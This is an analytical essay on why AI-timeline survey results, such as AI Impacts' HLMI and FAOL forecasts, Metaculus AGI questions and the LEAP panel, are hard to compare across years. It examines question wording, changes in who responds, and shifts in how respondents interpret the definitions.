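AI Impacts noted that its 2016 survey gave later dates than the earlier surveys it knew of, whose medians ranged from 2035 to 2050. This was surprising given how fast machine learning had progressed, but less so because AI Impacts had changed the definition, partly out of fear that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

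It is unknown how much of the 17 years comes from the definition. Müller and Bostrom wrote that it would be interesting to repeat their exact questionnaire later. If AI Impacts had asked some of its 2016 respondents the old question, comparing their answers with those of the other respondents would have directly measured the effect of the new wording.

Extending the series further back makes it more erratic. At a 2011 conference, the median forecast for "human-level machine intelligence" was 2050. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 participants gave AI a 50 percent chance of passing a third-grade exam by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The first forecast on a chart starting in 2009 could therefore be 2030 or 2045, depending on which of the questions put to the same people was used.

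A third survey used the name HLMI for yet another milestone. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports when 2,000 Americans, surveyed in 2018, expected machines to beat the median human at "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today". Combined using the AI Impacts method, their answers reach a 50 percent chance in 2026, 35 years before the researchers' 2061.

GovAI suspects that the different definitions don't explain this 35-year gap, partly because it seems too large. But in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, two groups of researchers who were randomly assigned different wordings gave dates 77 years apart, so a difference in wording could easily produce a gap of 35 years.

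The other reason is a 2017 pilot study in which Americans also gave early dates. GovAI says the pilot used the researchers' definition, but the question it prints is about computers with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is a much lower standard. The pilot therefore doesn't show how the public would have answered the strict question. GovAI may still be partly right, since it also cites a survey by Toby Walsh in which non-experts gave a median of 2039 and experts 2061.

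### From HLMI to the weakly general AI question

Mixing can also exaggerate a shift. In 2016, researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061. In October 2026, the median on Metaculus' weakly general AI question was September 2027. Treating these as answers to the same question would make AGI appear to have come 34 years closer in a decade.

The Metaculus question wasn't open in 2016, but forecasts on both questions exist at or near three later dates, and a chart could switch from one question to the other at any of them. The table uses whole calendar years.

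| Switch made in | HLMI's own shift before it | Jump between questions | Weakly general question's own shift after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 years earlier | 31 years earlier | 1 year earlier |
| 2023 | 14 years earlier | 21 years earlier | 1 year later |
| December 2024 | 19 years earlier | 16 years earlier | 1 year later |

Each row adds up to 34 years. Depending on the date of the switch, between 16 and 31 of those years come from replacing a question about every human task with one about four tests. Those 16 to 31 years also include the effect of switching from researchers to Metaculus users and from an averaged curve to a median.

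Forecasts from differently worded questions can be listed together safely if nobody reads the list as a trend. Hadshar puts the 2061 HLMI forecast in the same table as Metaculus' forecasts of 2028 and 2040, and explains below the table which definitions are stricter. Someone who copies the years into a chart can easily leave out that explanation.

### Trying to join two questions with a correction

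Statisticians have a similar problem with price indices. The basket of goods behind an index goes out of date, so they replace it. To avoid a false jump, they price the old and new baskets in the same month and scale the new series to match the old one in that month. If the old index is at 120 and the new one at 100, they multiply every later value of the new index by 1.2. This works well as long as the prices of the two baskets would have kept rising at similar rates.

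Forecasts could in principle be joined in the same way, by measuring the gap between two questions once and applying it from then on. HLMI and FAOL are the best candidates because AI Impacts put both questions to random groups from the same pool and combined the answers with the same method.

In 2022, the FAOL forecast was about 105 years later than the HLMI forecast. Suppose AI Impacts had then dropped the FAOL question, and analysts had estimated its answer by adding 105 years to the HLMI date. Their estimate for 2024 would have been 2147, but respondents actually answered 2098. The analysts would have reported that the FAOL forecast had moved 17 years earlier since 2022, when it had actually moved 66 years earlier.

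On Metaculus, the general AI median was about 12 years later than the weakly general AI median in October 2022, but only about 3 years later in October 2026. Subtracting 12 years from the 2026 general AI median of November 2030 would put the weakly general system in November 2018, before the question existed.

Correcting for different wording by a fixed number of years fails because it assumes that both forecasts move by the same amount. Forecasts for more distant milestones can move further, so the gap usually narrows as both milestones approach.

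Multiplying might work better than adding, so the last column below divides the years until the later milestone by the years until the earlier one.

| Questions | Date of forecasts | Gap in years | Ratio of years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL and HLMI | 2016 | 77 | 2.7 |
| | 2022 | 105 | 3.8 |
| | 2023 | 69 | 3.9 |
| | December 2024 | 56 | 4.1 |
| General and weakly general AI | October 2022 | About 12 | About 3.1 |
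| | July 2023 | 6 | 3.3 |
| | October 2025 | 6 | 3.9 |
| | October 2026 | 3 | 4.7 |

Since 2022, the ratios have changed much less than the gaps. An analyst who multiplied the 18 years remaining until HLMI, as of 2024, by the 2022 ratio would have put FAOL in 2093, only five years too early. The same method puts the weakly general system in early 2028, about five months too late, but that is a large error for a forecast only ten months away.

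The method fails over the longer period. With the 2016 ratio, the estimate for FAOL in 2024 would have been 2073, 25 years too early. Between 2016 and 2022, the years remaining until HLMI fell from 45 to 37 while those until FAOL rose from 122 to 142, but a fixed multiplier would have shown both falling. The rise may have been mostly noise, but an analyst who relied on the correction would have missed it.

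The gap between FAOL and HLMI also depends on the probability at which it is measured. In 2023, FAOL was 10 years later than HLMI at the 10 percent point and 69 years later at the 50 percent point. In Adamczewski's figures for the original curves, FAOL was 20 years later at the 20 percent point (2051 against 2031) and more than 700 years later at the 80 percent point (2843 against 2110). The 2843 date comes largely from the fitted curves, since few respondents can have had a view about a year that distant.

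The gap between the plain median answers for HLMI and FAOL was 50 years in both 2016 and 2023. Among respondents asked for years in 2016, the median time to a 50 percent chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. In 2023, the medians were 20 and 70 years, according to Adamczewski's table. Adding a fixed number of years to the HLMI answer therefore gives the FAOL answer in both surveys, but multiplying by a fixed ratio doesn't. This is the reverse of the result for the aggregate forecasts since 2022. The match may be partly luck, because people favour round numbers and the median tends to move in steps of five or ten years.

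An analyst can check whether a correction for differences in wording still holds only by continuing to ask both questions. The correction is then unnecessary, because the analyst can compare answers to the same question across years.

### What the gap between HLMI and FAOL means

The gap between the two Metaculus questions makes sense, because one is meant to be harder and so should have a later date. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is in the wrong direction. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do all the tasks in any job, so on a literal reading HLMI should arrive at the same time as FAOL or later. AI Impacts pointed out this problem in 2016, adding that respondents expected HLMI even before the automation of one particular job, AI researcher.

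The FAOL question explicitly excludes adoption, though Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a requirement that would explain the later date. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, perhaps because the word "occupation" made them think of employers and unions. That would be an effect of the wording rather than a difference between the milestones.

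No respondent predicted that AI would surpass people at everything and then remain mostly unused for generations. That pause appears only when somebody compares the two groups' answers. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect it, and suspects that they hadn't thought about it very hard. A researcher who had to answer both questions might well have noticed the conflict and changed one of the dates.

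A third way of asking gives a date close to the HLMI forecast. The survey asks researchers how long they have worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extrapolated each person's rate of progress, which in 2023 put the median area 19 years from human-level performance, compared with 24 years for the HLMI forecast and 93 for the FAOL forecast. This supports the HLMI date only modestly, because doing "every task" depends on the slowest area, and the 19 years describe the median one.

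Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of a single question and gives them equal weight. His combined 50 percent year for the 2023 survey is 2073. One of his reasons for combining them is that readers otherwise pick whichever date they like. Of the 20 publications he checked that cited the 2023 results, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those mentioned only HLMI, and one mentioned both.

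His combined date is a reasonable summary of one survey, but comparing it with the 2060 HLMI forecast from 2022 would mix differently worded questions. The comparison would suggest that researchers had moved their date 13 years later, even though their HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier.

According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 survey still couldn't fully explain the gap.

### Does the effect of wording cancel out?

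A sceptic can also use these wording effects against like-for-like comparisons. If asking about jobs instead of tasks moves the date by 69 years, the sceptic can argue, researchers had no settled date in mind and must have made one up when they read the question. Adamczewski mentions this view in a footnote, writing that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". On that view, a 19-year shift in HLMI dates is weak evidence of what researchers believe, because a trivial change to the question would have had a larger effect.

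AI Impacts found that the answers to its questions depended heavily on the framing. Careless drafting can't easily explain this, because AI Impacts tested the questions on people who said aloud how they interpreted them as they answered.

Experienced forecasters can be inconsistent as well. After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year. Hadshar reports that the median expert gave 16 percent by 2070 when the question was worded as being about "transformative AI", but 10 percent by 2100 when it was worded as being only about growth. The event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100.

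The usual reply is that a steady bias cancels out. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy still shows correctly that someone has lost five. In the same way, suppose each answer is the sum of a belief and a bias that depends on the wording:

answer(t) = belief(t) + bias

Subtracting an earlier answer from a later answer to the same question removes the bias and leaves the change in belief. AI Impacts relies on this reasoning when it says it can report changes accurately because its questions are nearly identical, even though it sees little reason to consider the forecasts themselves highly reliable.

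The changing gaps are a problem for this reply. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, researchers have one underlying belief about it, and the gap between the dates is the difference between two biases. That gap fell by 49 years between 2022 and 2024. Leaving chance aside, at least one of the biases must have changed by about 25 years or more. That is more than the HLMI date shifted over the same period, and we can't tell from the data which bias changed.

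If HLMI and FAOL are different events, the gap may have changed because researchers revised their beliefs about one more than the other, even if both biases stayed the same. But the rewording would then not be trivial, so the sceptic would lose the best example of a trivial rewording with a huge effect.

A third possibility is that the bias stayed the same but doesn't add a fixed number of years. Suppose researchers think HLMI has a constant 1.9 percent chance of arriving each year, but give the same event a quarter of that chance when the question is about jobs. The 50 percent dates are then ln(2)/0.019 and ln(2)/0.00475 years away, or about 36 and 146. If the researchers later double both yearly chances, the dates are about 18 and 73 years away. The gap has halved from about 109 years to 55, although the jobs wording still cuts the yearly chance to a quarter.

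Those invented numbers are close to the real ones. The aggregate forecast for HLMI went from 37 years away in 2022 to 18 years away in 2024, and the forecast for FAOL went from 142 years away to 74. AI Impacts described the change between 2022 and 2023 as a drop of one to five decades, depending on the question. The years remaining fell by about 35 percent for both HLMI and FAOL.

This only partly supports the reply. Anyone who tries enough scales will find one on which two series agree, and this one fits neither the aggregate forecasts from 2016 nor the plain medians. If it is the right scale for the years since 2022, a steady wording effect cancels out when the change is measured as a percentage, but not when it is measured in years. The 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 and the 48-year shift for FAOL would then each be specific to the wording of that question.

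The sceptic has a harder time explaining why the answers moved at all, since unchanged wording can't by itself produce a different answer. Separate random groups gave earlier dates for both HLMI and FAOL in 2023 than in 2022, and earlier still in 2024. Sarma and colleagues also find that recent forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions of AGI, though by very different amounts. A sceptic can still argue that the answers moved because the public mood about AI changed, which might especially sway people with no settled date.

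## What identical wording does not hold constant

Answers to an identically worded question can change because people changed their minds, because different people answered, or because respondents interpreted the words differently. Researchers' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shifted by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. A change in who answered is unlikely to explain that shift, but a change in interpretation is harder to rule out because there is little evidence about it.

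### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The 2024 round probably used the same six venues, since AI Impacts sent almost as many invitations as the year before.

If authors from the added venues expected HLMI much sooner, the longer invitation list alone could have produced the shift. To check, Grace and colleagues split the 2023 participants into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58 percent) and those who had not. The two groups' 50 percent years differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for full automation of labor (FAOL).

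Grace and colleagues give no separate 50 percent year for respondents from the original two conferences, but it can be estimated from the gaps between them and the other respondents. The others make up 42 percent of the sample, so leaving them out should move the combined date by roughly 42 percent of the gap. That is about a month for HLMI and between two and three years for FAOL, too little to explain the shifts of 13 and 48 years.

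Surveys that draw on the same conferences can still sample from different groups of people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the authors from the 2021 meetings and received 738 responses, a response rate of 17 percent. That implies it contacted about 4,300 people from a full list of about 8,700. Unless the two teams collected names very differently, the group more than tripled in three years.

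A growing field's average forecast can change without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 100 researchers expect HLMI in 2060 on average, and 200 newcomers then join who expect it in 2045. The average becomes 2050, so a new representative survey would correctly find a date ten years earlier than before.

Turnover probably doesn't explain the change in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart. Even if half the field had been replaced in that time, turnover could explain the change only if the newcomers expected HLMI about 26 years sooner than the people they replaced. Grace and colleagues also found that neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the 2023 forecasts, though they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people. Turnover had more time to affect forecasts between 2016 and 2023. The median respondent in 2023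 had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so many had probably not entered the field by 2016.

### Who declines to answer

Of the researchers invited, 17 percent responded in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10 percent in 2024. A low response rate distorts the shift in forecasts between years only if the kinds of people who decline change.

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the overall rate, and people from Asia at 84 percent.

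Of these characteristics, region had the clearest link to the HLMI date. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so the published 2023 date is probably a little too late. A change in their share of the sample could also create a false shift, but only a small one. A rise of 20 percentage points between two rounds would move the combined date about two years earlier. Among people whose region is known, the share was about 39 percent both in 2023 and in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

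Researchers' opinions may also affect whether they respond, and these are harder to check than their careers. Someone excited by ChatGPT may have been more willing to answer a survey on the future of AI in 2023 than a year earlier, and a public profile wouldn't show that. AI Impacts tries to limit such effects by keeping its invitations vague and paying respondents. In a 2023 pilot, it offered some people $50 and others nothing. Those offered money responded much more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. But it has varied the payment over the years, which may also have changed who responds.

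Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have dominated the sample. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people decline the survey because of their views, and a very small informal poll suggested that these people might make up about 10 percent of non-respondents. Most of AI Impacts' published checks for this bias concern the survey's questions about human extinction, not its questions about dates.

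### Newcomers on Metaculus

On Metaculus, the group of forecasters can change within weeks. In one month in spring 2022, the number of people who had forecast on the weakly general AI question rose from 284 to 354, while the median forecast date moved earlier.

The 70 newcomers by themselves could have moved the median from 50 percent to about 38 percent of the way through the original forecasts. This assumes that none of the original 284 changed their forecasts and that every newcomer chose a date earlier than the old median. The middle of 354 forecasts is around the 177th. With 70 newcomers ahead of it, the new median is around the 107th of the original forecasts.

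Whether new forecasters alone could explain a fall of several years in the median depends on how widely the original forecasts were spread. Their effect could also have been larger than in an unweighted median, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. A median for only those people who forecast both before and after the fall would show how much of it came from people changing their minds.

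### The 2019 survey and the people it asked twice

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues did ask some of the same people twice. It had two samples, which answered different questions.

The main sample came from the 2,652 authors at the 2018 conferences. Most answered in September and October 2019, and some in March 2020, after the team corrected a technical error. The survey received 524 responses (20 percent), of which 289 contained usable forecasts of "human-level machine intelligence". Despite the similar name, this was an easier milestone than HLMI:

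| | HLMI | 2019 main sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task | More than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Not mentioned |
| List of tasks | None | O*NET, a database of the tasks in current occupations |

The main sample's 50 percent year was 2060. This is not directly comparable with the 2016 survey's 2061, because Zhang and colleagues combined the forecasts differently. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, as AI Impacts does, but then drew a single group curve from the median shape and median scale of those curves. The same method gives 2058 for the 2016 survey, so the main sample's forecast is two years later, a difference well within what chance could produce.

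Zhang and colleagues describe the forecasts as stable. But the new definition sets an easier milestone, which should have an earlier date, so researchers may have become more cautious without the forecasts showing it. Or they may have paid little attention to the definition. We can't tell which from the result, because both the respondents and the wording changed.

The second sample kept both the same. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied (24 percent). They could match 49 of the 84 to a usable HLMI forecast from 2016 in the same answer format. These 49 people saw the 2016 definition again, with the same answer options. The definition, as Zhang and colleagues print it, includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This makes it more likely that respondents saw the assumption in 2016, although it is missing from the write-ups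 of that round.

Between 2016 and 2019, the year by which the group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076. Its probability of HLMI by 2050 fell from 31 to 18 percent. These people appear to have become more cautious during three years of rapid progress in AI.

With 49 people, though, the change could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeatedly reshuffling the answers between the two years at random. The reshuffled curves differed as much as the real ones in about 10 percent of cases, so the change was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

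The two answer formats also disagree:

| Format | People | Measure | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 27 | Median years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Fixed years | 22 | Median chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

In the fixed-probabilities group, the median date moved earlier, from 2063 to 2059, and the overall change in answers was far from statistically significant (p = 0.86). The later date for all respondents combined therefore comes mainly from 22 people in the fixed-years group. Their change (p = 0.026) just misses the usual significance threshold after an adjustment for testing both groups.

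The group may also differ from the researchers who didn't reply. Only 14 percent of those who replied took their first degree in Asia, compared with 29 percent of those who didn't. A difference like that can affect the level of the forecast, but it can't by itself create a change between two answers from the same person.

The table below compares what each design held constant. The last two rows use the method of Zhang and colleagues.

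| Comparison | People | Words | Change in the 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 to 2022 | Mostly different | Nearly identical | 1 or 2 years earlier |
| AI Impacts, 2022 to 2023 | New sample, more venues | Nearly identical | 13 years earlier |
| 2016 survey to 2019 main sample | Mostly different | Changed | 2 years later |
| 2016 respondents asked again in 2019 | Same | Same | 14 years later, not significant |

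In the recontacted group, the same people answered the same HLMI question twice, but the second round came before the large shift. Their answers fit the AI Impacts finding that researchers' dates hardly moved earlier between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't report a similar comparison for 2022 and 2023, though one may be possible because some researchers probably answered both surveys.

The 2019 survey also shows how a changed question can sometimes reveal a change of opinion. Respondents estimated in 2016 when certain tasks would be feasible for AI, and in 2019 when an AI would do them publicly, which can't happen before they are feasible. The harder wording could explain a later date in 2019 but not an earlier one. The main sample gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 tasks. The date for writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034.

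### A panel that keeps its members

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, might eventually provide a better comparison. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a three-year project that surveys the same experts repeatedly. The project also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

As of June 2026, LEAP had not repeated a question about the date of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of questions and includes the first question the institute had ever repeated, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that when the panel first answered it, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century".

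In the same wave, panellists forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. These dates are a baseline and can't show a shift until the panel answers the same question again.

Even within one wave, panellists may not have the same information. The eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026 and asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. The best model could then do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result for a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos. Panellists who answered in April could not have known about it. This is a reason to record the date of each answer, since such news ought to change a forecast.

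A panel has drawbacks too. Members drop out, and those who stay may think harder about AGI because they are asked about it repeatedly. The panel also gets older and leaves out people who have joined the field since it was formed. It can show whether its members have changed their minds, but measuring what the field now believes requires a new sample.

### When the same words mean something else

Some words refer to different things at different dates. One task in the AI Impacts surveys is to prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today". The wording was the same in 2022 and 2023, but "today" meant a date fourteen months later in the second survey. Another task is to explain a machine's moves in any computer game that machines can play well, a set that grows as machines learn more games.

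The phrase "human workers" in the HLMI definition has a similar problem. In 2016, a respondent would probably have pictured a translator working alone. A respondent today might picture one who uses AI to write the first draft. The second translator would be harder for machines to beat, so the milestone may have become more demanding even though its wording has not changed. The 2019 main survey avoided this by specifying people paid to do the task in 2019. For one task, a hacking competition, it also required that the human team make no substantial use of AI.

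"Every task" is more open to interpretation. Someone who has never used a capable AI system may think of a few famous hard problems. After months with a chatbot, the same person might think of all the small things it gets wrong and read the phrase more strictly. Another user might be so impressed that the chatbot's failures seem minor, and read the phrase more loosely. Stricter readings would hide part of a shift toward earlier dates, while looser readings would exaggerate it.

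Forecasters' interpretation of "Turing test" could also become stricter or looser. A forecaster who talks to chatbots every day might expect the judges to be good at spotting them, and so imagine a harder test than they would have in 2020. Another might think that current systems already pass. Metaculus' detailed criteria leave less room for interpretation, but still some, because they can't determine how skilled future judges will be.

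Some indirect evidence suggests that people disagree about whether AI has met a milestone. Zhang and colleagues counted the poker task as achieved in July 2019, when a system called Pluribus beat top human players, and dropped it from their survey. AI Impacts kept its version, about winning the World Series of Poker, and in 2023 respondents as a group still expected this to happen in the future. They may not have heard of Pluribus, or they may have thought that winning a large tournament takes more than beating a few professionals, but we can't tell which from the dates they gave.

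In 2023, researchers expected AI to prove publishable theorems only shortly before HLMI. Among respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, the expected wait for HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years since 2022, but the expected wait for theorems had barely changed (a rise of 0.1 years, with an interval from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 7.4). This is the pattern we would expect if researchers had begun to read "every task" in the definition of HLMI more loosely. But they may instead have thought that the advances of 2023 did little for mathematics, and a single task is weak evidence either way.

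Even the people who write a question can misstate what its answers mean. One LEAP question asked experts what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23 percent. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute had reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The two are different because an expert who is certain that 23 of every 100 panellists will choose "rapid" may be certain that most will choose something else. The institute later corrected its report.

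None of this measures whether respondents' interpretations of the HLMI definition have changed over time. The most direct evidence would come from asking respondents in each round to explain the definition in their own words. The think-aloud tests that AI Impacts ran on its questions come close, but it hasn't published people's explanations. Also, a test before one survey can't show how interpretations differ between surveys.

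A cheaper method would be to describe an invented system and ask respondents whether it counts as HLMI. The system might do every office job better and more cheaply than people but be unable to repair a roof. If 10 percent said yes in one round and 40 percent in the next, respondents would be interpreting the same definition more loosely. AI Impacts could put this question to a random part of its next sample, after the HLMI forecast so that it couldn't influence the dates people give. The first round would only set a baseline, and it is too late to collect one for 2016 or 2022.
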